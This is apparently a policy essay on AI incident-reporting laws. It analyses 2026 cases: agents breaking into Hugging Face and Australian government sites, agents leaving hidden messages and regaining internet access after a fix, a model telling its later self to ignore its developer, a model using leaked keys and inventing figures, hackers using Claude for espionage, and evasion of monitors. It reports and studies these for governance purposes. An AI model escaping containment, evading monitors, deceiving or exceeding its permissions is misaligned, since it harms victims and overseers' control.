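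Developers voluntarily disclosed three of the eight incidents, and the other five became public through the victim, outside researchers, a newspaper or a government. None became public because a law required it. The same is true of Meta's breakout and the British test, which Meta and the UK institute disclosed themselves. GovAI likewise finds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

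This test is harsh on laws that keep reports confidential, since a report can work as intended without the public hearing of it. A fairer test is whether an authority learned something it wouldn't otherwise have known. The Commission heard about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents at most a few days before it could have read about them. It heard about the RubyGems incident without any formal report. The Commission might also have been notified about the wiki, but outsiders had found it first.

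The law may have encouraged disclosure indirectly, since a developer that has to brief the Commission anyway loses less by publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have been more open because enforcement was about to begin. But Anthropic says it conducted its review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review that followed the same incident. Much of the year's record therefore exists because the victim of that incident, Hugging Face, happened to have good enough security to catch an intruder.

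All of this evidence comes from incidents that became public, so it gives a distorted picture. If a developer reported an incident to the AI Office and both kept it secret, the table would omit it even though the law had worked. The Next Web described the wiki report as the first serious-incident report since the office gained its powers, which suggests there were few earlier ones, but journalists may not hear of confidential filings. California's first anonymised summary, due from January 2027, could help fill this gap.

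Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing too. The known incidents involve models from only four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), while more than 30 companies received the AI Office's requests. Some of the other companies may have models too weak to break into anything, and some may never have searched their records as Anthropic did. Until they search, having no reported incidents doesn't show whether a developer is careful.

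## What developers changed after the incidents

OpenAI tightened its security considerably after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and searched its records for similar cases. OpenAI also began disclosing more to the public. The timing suggests that the incidents and the abilities of newer models caused most of the security changes, and that discoveries by outsiders caused most of the changes in disclosure. There is little sign that reporting laws caused either set of changes.

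| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | OpenAI locks away the model mainly responsible and delays training runs | Security | OpenAI discovered what its agents had done |
| 23 July | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests and searches its records | Security | OpenAI had announced its incident two days earlier |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and isolates its models more strictly | Security | Astra, a model in development, had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability |
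| 16 September | OpenAI publishes rules for disclosing misalignment | Disclosure | Outside researchers had exposed the wiki incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises to Australia | Disclosure | The prime minister had announced the Medicare intrusion |
| 28 September | OpenAI decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Security | The model had shown a tendency to deceive users |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Mainly security | Several months of incidents |
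| By October | OpenAI monitors all training by reinforcement learning, and all tests, of its most capable models | Security | Outside testers had found gaps |

### OpenAI's research systems

OpenAI tried to fix the weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in before the break-in happened. Since May, agents in training had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. When their activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, the security team closed one known loophole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board by 8 July. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the managers who led the July repair didn't understand its significance.

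OpenAI did much more after a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents. It locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. In August, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the largest planned run and much of the research on Astra and on hacking stayed on hold until OpenAI could meet a tougher security standard.

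On 26 August OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening access to model weights. It was also putting more computing power into monitoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also describes a system that inspects tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead.

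OpenAI's monitoring still had large gaps in July. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, reports several ways an agent could evade that system. When the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. In November it said it also monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)).

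This monitoring could help developers notice incidents sooner. Reporting deadlines don't affect the time it takes to notice an incident, which may have been the longest part of the delay in the Medicare case.

### Whether the measures worked

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for an urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This is plausible, but it is a weak test of the monitors because OpenAI improved them with hindsight, using the kinds of behaviour it had found in the Hugging Face investigation. They may miss methods that differ from last summer's, and the agents needed only days to get round the July repair.

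Some of the changes don't depend on recognising tricks. An agent that can only read stored web pages would find it much harder to break into a stranger's server, and an inspector could check that restriction fairly easily. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, telling Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from weak internal controls combined with models that had improved faster than expected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If OpenAI's controls were that weak, even ordinary precautions should have reduced the risk.

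All eight of the year's best-documented incidents had begun by August, but that is only weak evidence so far that security has improved since. Anthropic took about three months to find its April break-ins, so a break-in from September or October could easily still be undiscovered.

### Anthropic's pause and review

OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to review its old tests, which is the clearest example from 2026 of one developer learning from another's incident. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to the AI Office, Anthropic would have had to wait for the office to pass on the lesson.

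The pause in cybersecurity testing is harder to count as an improvement. It prevents further incidents during tests, but developers also use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. The benefit will last only if the tests resume with better isolation. The review had a more lasting benefit because Anthropic and its contractor learned from it that their test machines were online.

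Political pressure was also growing when Anthropic began its review. That day, members of Congress introduced two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The first would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident. But neither bill would have given Anthropic a reason to search its old test records that same day.

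### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misalignment

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misalignment, together with its first six reports. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
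| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership. Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote on whether to disclose a case. The company says it favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers.

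The six reports cover far milder events than the reporting laws do. One unreleased model, when summarising its work for its own later use, added instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys, used one, and invented company earnings when it still couldn't find the figures it needed. A group of agents put a workbook on public hosting services, although they had been told to use only local files. None of this appears to have caused any of the AI Act's four harms, and California's law would almost certainly not require a report either. The public therefore learned about these near misses, and which company was responsible, from a voluntary scheme that goes further than the law.

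The scheme has no firm deadline for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions both involved third parties, so they would probably have gone on the slowest track. By 16 September, OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for at least five weeks and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier, but the intrusion wasn't among the six reports. A scheme that allows such delays can't be relied on to warn outsiders quickly, although it is normal to delay public disclosure until the victim can fix the vulnerability.

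OpenAI also controls the criteria for disclosure. After the Medicare news, it said that a separate incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare hadn't met its criterion because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

The targets also can't speed up detection. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six incidents to October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months. If both are correct, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the earliest incident.

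A voluntary scheme also lasts only as long as the company finds it worthwhile. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically led to punishment. His colleague Chris Parker prefers the product-recall model, which gives firms reasons to disclose defects and sets credible consequences for failing to act. Parker's approach is closer to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend, and it does not reward a company just for confessing.

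### Promises to Australia and the White House

In its apology to Australia, OpenAI mainly promised better communication. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) commits the company to working with the country on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in early October and described new measures against rogue agents (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). But OpenAI attributed the safeguards in its September apology to the Hugging Face incident, so Australian pressure can't have been their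 original cause.

The White House accord covers more companies. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September and committed to four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

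For now the accord is a set of promises, and a signatory that breaks them risks little beyond embarrassment. The audits could be valuable if independent people carried them out and published their findings, but they would do much less if only a company's own board read them. Publishing inspection findings improved safety in American workplaces.

### What prompted the changes

The reporting duty probably didn't cause the security measures. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, Article 55 of the AI Act had applied for more than 11 months and California's law for six, yet OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI started taking measures in July, before the AI Office gained its power to fine on 2 August, though that power may have encouraged the measures OpenAI took in August. OpenAI had also promised a technical report when it announced the incident on 21 July (OpenAI,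 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, two days before that report appeared and too late to have prompted it.

Breach-notification laws led to wider use of encryption. At OpenAI, the clearest effect of the AI laws is a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was in place by May 2026. It has sections on "systemic risk" and "critical safety incidents", the terms used in EU and Californian law, and includes steps for detection, investigation and external reporting. The late-May warning signs still didn't reach the people who needed to know. The measures OpenAI took after July apply to misbehaving models in general, whether or not a law lists the resulting harm. A company that only wanted to avoid reportable events would have taken narrower measures.

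OpenAI's own explanations concern what it had learned about its models. It attributes the August measures to the incident and, separately, to Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI thinks misuse could cause severe harm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that training was slowing because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz).

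These explanations flatter OpenAI, since pausing over a very powerful model looks better than pausing over missed warnings. I still find them largely believable, because pausing training and holding back a finished model are expensive. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, and OpenAI didn't release a successor until November. Outsiders could hardly have demanded a pause over abilities they hadn't seen. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses another misaligned internal model that OpenAI had taken offline to build new safeguards, apparently before the Hugging Face news.

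A company's own concern can depend partly on publicity, though. After July, OpenAI could expect journalists and researchers to look for its next failure, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been much more embarrassing than the first. Breach-notification laws are supposed to create this kind of incentive, but here the scrutiny came from the victim's announcement and outside researchers.

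The timing strongly suggests that outside exposure prompted OpenAI's disclosure rules. Researchers published their account of the wiki incident on Friday 4 September. The next day OpenAI, whose leaders had known about the incident for weeks, admitted that it hadn't disclosed it and promised a reporting framework (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). The framework followed 11 days later.

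OpenAI may have had further motives for what it put in the rules. Chen said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed, and hoped the framework would inform "shared standards and regulations". A company that writes the first rules has a good chance of influencing the compulsory ones. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that, the weekend before the framework appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a temporary pause in developing frontier models and Altman backed the idea. That debate may have influenced how OpenAI presented its rules, but OpenAI had promised them a week earlier.

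Demands from the affected company are harder to assess. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July meant that OpenAI couldn't have kept the break-in quiet for long. Wheatley writes that Hugging Face told OpenAI about the incident, but OpenAI says its own alert came first and that it then notified Hugging Face. The two companies presented themselves as partners in the investigation.

Lawsuits seem to have mattered little so far. Fischer and Presta argue that developers mostly aren't responsible when their agents hack someone, because the main US computer-crime law requires proof that the attacker intended to gain unauthorised access. Most of the incidents also exposed no personal data, so the usual customer claims don't arise. Negligence claims wouldn't require intent, so developers could still face civil liability.

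There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how the incidents affected developers' sales, valuations or insurance premiums, so it is still unknown how much disclosing an AI incident costs a developer. The cost may be lower than for a data breach, which has no promotional value, because news that a model broke into another company also advertises how capable the model is. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept its report on the earlier misaligned model off its official account because it feared that people would see the report as self-promotional hype.

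### What a test of the reporting duty would need

Comparing security before and after a reporting duty takes effect can show the duty's effect only if little else changes at the same time. The AI Office's power to fine began 12 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident and in the same month as the Astra pause, so nobody can separate the effects of these three events. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, when less else is changing, but for a developer that already has to report in California, they mainly shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Researchers could use that change to test whether a shorter deadline speeds up reports, but could learn little about whether a duty to report improves security.

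Comparing developers that a law covers with those it doesn't is difficult too, because laws cover the most capable models, which are also the most able to escape. Comparing models just above and just below the AI Act's computing threshold would be fairer, but so few companies are above it that one unusual company could change the result.

The number of reported incidents is as ambiguous a measure here as it is for data breaches. Counting break-ins in test records would be better, but they are rare. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1.1 million comparable runs before the change and as many after it. More would be needed if the runs were not independent, and Anthropic's six break-ins came from only three incidents.

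Outside testers who try to defeat a developer's safeguards can learn more from far fewer attempts. METR and Redwood have done this for OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. If the same team repeated the exercise with the same time and access, it could show whether the monitoring had improved. To show that a reporting duty caused the improvement, testers would have to repeat the exercise at several developers, some newly covered by a duty and some not, before and after it took effect.

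## Misuse, loss of control and stolen models compared with leaked data

The economic argument for breach notification applies fairly well to stolen model weights, less well to misuse and least well to loss of control. A reporting duty gives a developer a reason to prevent incidents only if the developer detects an incident, recognises that the law covers it, reports it, faces consequences for it, and can spend money to make another one less likely.

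The chances of detecting an incident, recognising it as reportable and reporting it multiply, so a low chance at any one step keeps the overall reporting rate low. Suppose a developer detects half of its incidents, recognises half of those as reportable and reports 80% of those. The authorities then hear of one incident in five, and a notice cost of €10 million adds only €2 million to the average cost of an incident. In the earlier worked example, that would lower the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 8.3%, whereas full reporting would lower it to 5%.

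The table gives a rough judgement of each step.

| Step | Leaked personal data | Stolen weights | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting it | Firms miss many intrusions | About as hard as for leaked data | Feasible on the developer's own service, nearly impossible once people can download the model | Hard, because an agent's actions can look like ordinary work |
| Recognising it as reportable | Usually clear | Disputable in the EU; in California, only after a death or injury | Only after serious harm | Rarely, unless someone suffers harm |
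| Reporting it | Tempting to hide | Easy to hide, since no customer need suffer | Developers often publish cases they have stopped | Easy to hide if the victim can't trace the agent |
| Bearing a cost | Lawsuits, investors and sometimes customers | Large if a competitor gets the model | Small, because most of the blame falls on the attacker | Uncertain |
| Reducing the risk | Known measures | Mostly the same measures | Partly, at some expense to honest users | Containment helps; changing the model's behaviour is unreliable |

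### Stolen weights

A developer that wants to protect its weights knows roughly which measures to take, and they are much the same as those a shop would use to protect its customer database. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists encryption, digital and physical access controls, software updates and staff screening among the measures developers could report on. It also suggests full incident reports whenever outsiders gain access to the weights or an insider leaks them.

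Encryption protects model weights less well than it protects the data on a lost laptop, though. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder in the right part of the network may find a usable copy.

When model weights are stolen, the weakest steps are recognizing the theft and reporting it. Under current laws, the theft may not count as a reportable incident until someone uses the weights to cause harm. Until then, no customer has lost anything or expects to be notified, and the thief has good reason to keep quiet. A stolen customer list often comes to light when criminals use it, but people attacked with a stolen model may never learn which model was used.

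A developer's own loss from stolen weights depends on who has them. If a competitor sells a cheap copy of the model, the developer loses customers, so it would guard against that without any law. A foreign intelligence service that secretly runs the model on its own servers takes no customers away but harms the people it spies on. A reporting duty could add most to the developer's incentive to protect the weights in the second case, where outsiders are also least likely to find out about the theft.

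LawAI's researchers propose making the theft itself reportable, which would fix the recognition problem with little added burden. Such thefts should be rare, and it is much easier to tell whether someone has copied a file than whether a model has deceived its developer. None of the well-documented incidents of 2026 involved stolen weights, so nobody yet knows how developers would behave.

### Misuse: an espionage campaign in 2025

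In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

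The hackers built a system that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

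Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that flag suspicious hacking requests and began building prototypes to detect such attacks earlier.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers used its own service, where their sustained activity eventually exposed them. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. A developer that releases its model's weights can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released a worm like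 that, the model's developer might have nothing to detect or report.

The law probably didn't require Anthropic to report the campaign. Article 55 of the AI Act already applied, but espionage doesn't fit neatly into the Act's four harms unless the data theft breached fundamental-rights duties. California's law hadn't taken effect yet.

Publishing the case seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The blame fell mainly on the hackers, the victims weren't necessarily Anthropic's customers, and the company also used the account to present Claude as a valuable tool for defenders. Other developers publish similar cases. A November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI misuse reports since February 2024, although the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

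These voluntary reports help other defenders, but they also suggest that developers would have little fear of a duty to report misuse, because companies wouldn't keep publishing them if each one hurt the business badly. But companies choose which cases to publish, and an attack that the developer stopped is easier to write about than one in which a hospital lost its files. Being required to report an attack like the one on the hospital might hurt a developer much more.

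More security spending can reduce misuse, but the hackers' cover story described work that honest security testers do every day, so a stricter filter would also turn away paying customers. Attackers banned by one developer can also switch to another developer's model or to one they can download, so tighter safeguards may only move some of the misuse elsewhere. By contrast, a firm that secures its own database protects that data whatever other firms do.

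Counts of published cases are as ambiguous as counts of data breaches. Malpedia, a library of information about malware, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 threat groups and the report on the 2025 campaign with one. The later report may simply have had a broader scope.

### Loss of control

Developers may find it harder to notice an escaped agent than an outside intruder. An agent is supposed to run programs and use passwords, so a forbidden action can look much like its normal work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of these were presumably ordinary faults, which should be easier to spot than an agent that fakes its logs. The paper adds that frequent alerts burden the people who check them, and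 that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information for investigators to reconstruct an incident.

After noticing a problem, the developer has to classify it. Fischer and Presta explain that European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but isn't binding. The voluntary US federal guidance is broader, but Hoefer notes that its definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. One example is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that hijacks a model that reads it.

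The exclusion makes sense for statistics, because a hijacked agent and one that strays on its own need different remedies. But the two may look identical in the first hours of an incident, so a law that used this definition would need to let developers report first and determine the cause later.

The last step is the most troublesome. Developers can strengthen containment, as OpenAI did with stricter isolation and closer monitoring, but they can't reliably produce a model that won't try to get out. Wei and Heim point out that developers can patch security flaws, while AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Buie-Moltz makes a similar point about product recalls: a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part, but an AI system may behave differently with each new instruction or setting.

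The incentive can fail completely if security spending has little effect. Suppose spending in the earlier worked example could reduce only a fifth of the risk. The first euro spent would then save the firm 40 cents if an incident cost it €10 million and 80 cents if it cost €20 million. Both savings are less than a euro, so the firm would spend nothing on security even if reporting doubled its cost per incident.

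Research into better remedies is another option, but it may take years and much of its benefit goes to competitors. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Amodei proposed a pause in September to let safety research catch up, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed it. Their support suggests that money alone won't quickly solve the problem, though some of them may also like the idea of their competitors slowing down.

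A developer can always reduce the risk by doing less, for example by delaying a training run or keeping a model away from the internet, but this can be very expensive. A notice that costs a company €10 million gives it almost no reason to accept a delay that costs €300 million. A reporting duty is therefore most likely to help with weak containment, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that containment needed much improvement.

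### Harm larger than the company

The economic argument is weaker still for catastrophes, which lawmakers worry about most, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but even if courts took everything the company owned, its expected loss would be only €50 million. A safety measure that cost €100 million a year and halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by €500 million a year but the company's expected loss by only €25 million, so the company wouldn't buy it.

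Economists call a company judgment-proof if an incident would leave it with nothing more to lose. The cost of giving notice of the incident can't change that company's decision, because customers and investors would have nothing left to take away. Higher fines don't help either.

A law could try to close the gap by charging the company for near misses instead. If 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe, the company has a near miss about every ten years, and each would have to cost it €9.5 billion to make up the missing €950 million a year. No company would volunteer a report at that price. Near-miss reports are therefore much more promising as warnings that officials and other developers can act on than as a way to frighten companies into better security.

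### Why the incentive could be stronger than the GDPR's

Despite these problems, there is a good case that reporting could affect AI developers more than the GDPR affects ordinary firms.

AI regulators have a large advantage over data-protection authorities because they oversee few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States debate and suggests that, with so few, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit of the AI Office in Brussels had 36 staff in July. If five to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, the unit had about two to seven staff per company, before counting later recruits. Data-protection authorities receive hundreds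 of notifications a day from every kind of organisation and can't give any firm that much attention.

These officials can also demand access to models, and the better informed they are, the riskier it is for a developer not to report an incident. With a 3% fine, the developer in the earlier example, which had a turnover of €20 billion, needed only about an 8% chance of discovery to make reporting worthwhile. A few officials who know a company well might easily raise the chance to that level.

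Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, which concerns high-risk systems, lists possible consequences besides fines, including orders, distribution restrictions, withdrawals and public disclosure of enforcement actions. If a developer earned €4 billion a year in Europe, losing that market for three months would cost it €1 billion in sales, more than the €600 million maximum fine in the example.

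AI incidents can also attract a lot of publicity. A prime minister personally announced the Medicare intrusion, and the White House demanded immediate disclosure after a set of visa applications that nobody processed. Investors may soon matter more. Anthropic filed in October for a stock-market listing, according to Hoefer's article. If a listed developer worth €500 billion lost the typical 1% after an announcement, its shareholders would lose €5 billion, more than eight times that maximum fine. Because one developer's incident can lead to new laws for all of them, developers have more reason than shops to want their competitors to be careful.

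This argument is strong for incidents that a developer has noticed and that outsiders might trace to it. The incentive to report and prevent such incidents could well be stronger than under the GDPR. The argument is weaker for incidents the developer hasn't noticed, because the prospect of a fine or hostile press coverage doesn't show engineers where to look. The chance of discovery may also be low for an agent that never leaves the company's network.

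Publicity is the least dependable part of the case. The reporting laws keep reports confidential, so publicity would have to come from another source, and the prospect of a €5 billion loss also gives developers a strong reason not to disclose incidents. Public interest may fade as AI incidents become common, as it did for data breaches.

### Near misses and internal use

Each of the main reform proposals would strengthen one or two weak steps, at a price.

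| Weak step | Proposed remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting incidents | Required logs | Less privacy, and more evidence for people who sue |
| Recognising them as reportable | Reports of near misses and of incidents during internal use | More reports, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Reporting them | Safe harbours and ways to trace agents | Weaker deterrence, if the protection is broad |
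| Bearing a cost | Published findings | Exposure of weaknesses, and a stronger temptation to hide |
| Reducing the risk | Independent investigations and shared lessons | Skilled staff and access to sensitive systems |

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and an estimate that near misses number up to 300 times as many as harmful events. AI incidents may follow a different pattern, but a law that requires reports only of major harm will usually give the regulator few cases to learn from.

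The EU already has a narrow route for reporting near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a near miss can reach the AI Office through an update to a developer's safety framework or model report. But the developer has to send the update only if it has reasonable grounds to think the event materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer makes that judgment itself, and it has an interest in finding that nothing material has changed.

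Developers object to broad triggers for mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that too many reports would hide the important ones, and that companies would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal duty. It also says voluntary channels suit near misses better. The forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, since its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

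The volume of reports is less of a worry with a handful of developers than it would be with thousands of hospitals, particularly if the developers can send a short periodic list. Arnold and Llerena suggest that light reporting duties can cover a wide range of events, while only a few require heavier disclosure. They also want regulators to have the authority to adjust the definitions, since some events will stop being informative once everyone understands them.

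It isn't clear that voluntary sharing is enough. The forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, and the forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements in its first year but doesn't describe any. Anthropic nevertheless searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026. Voluntary schemes can also attract few participants. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined a confidential near-miss programme modelled on the one in aviation.

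GovAI also wants the laws to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Arnold and Llerena explain that developers are often the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes beyond incidents and would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. On 18 September, before the Medicare intrusion became public, cmwlsn (2026), in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, drew attention to draft national rules in Australia that could require reports of "rogue AI" incidents.

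Reports on internal use would contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, which would make the authority that stores them a target for spies. To limit the damage, Kolt and colleagues would send details of how developers build their models only to government, and share information about risks and safeguards with competitors and outside experts. The government would still have many secrets to protect.

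### Required logs

A minimum logging standard would reduce the advantage a company gains by not looking for incidents. GovAI proposes that laws specify which data developers must preserve. Hoefer describes the voluntary federal guidance, which already recommends tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes work. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years, but that helps only after someone has noticed an incident.

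Logs can put privacy at risk because they may contain users' conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough to protect users, since researchers have shown that people can sometimes be identified again from such data. The privacy risk matters mainly for misuse, where a developer has to monitor its customers. Records of an agent in an internal test usually contain few outsiders' conversations, so lawmakers could require complete logs of these tests with much less harm to privacy.

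After both AI incidents and data breaches, companies that expect a lawsuit may deliberately write less down, a problem that Wei and Heim cite from cybersecurity research. A rule that sets minimum record-keeping requirements can partly prevent this. It can force a company to record what its AI agents did, but it is unlikely to make the company write a frank memo about why its engineers ignored a warning.

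GovAI's proposal for more reliable agent attribution addresses a related problem: victims may not know whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face caught its intruders without knowing which developer they came from. If victims could trace an agent to its developer, developers would take a greater risk by not reporting that their agents had got out of their systems. This would work only if an agent with a reason to remove its identifier couldn't do so, which is not assured.

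### Safe harbours

Protecting companies that report honestly should make them more willing to report. GovAI suggests piloting these protections, known as safe harbours, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits from regulators for firms that disclose near misses. India's AI guidelines include plans for a national incident database with no threat of penalty for reporting.

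Most of the evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting comes from individuals. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because AI developers compete fiercely and have no equivalent of the pilots' unions that help run some aviation reporting programmes.

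A safe harbour that also covered liability for the harm itself would weaken prevention, which is the problem Arlen and Kraakman identified. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes keeping liability for severe harms as a backstop, without a blanket safe harbour.

Near misses are the best place to start protecting reports from use in court. Nobody has been hurt, so nobody loses compensation, and the authorities gain reports they would otherwise rarely see. For harmful incidents, a law could keep the report out of court but let victims sue on other evidence. Kolt and colleagues would pair protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A confidential system needs such penalties because few outsiders can correct a false report.

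### Independent investigations and published findings

A developer's own account of an incident is likely to leave out the most embarrassing details. GovAI therefore wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by a plan to fix the failure and a check that the developer has carried it out. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a separate investigation agency alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

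Separating investigators from regulators has worked reasonably well in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American accidents but can't fine anyone, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. They also note that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports that would make their own supervision look bad, which is a smaller problem for an outside board.

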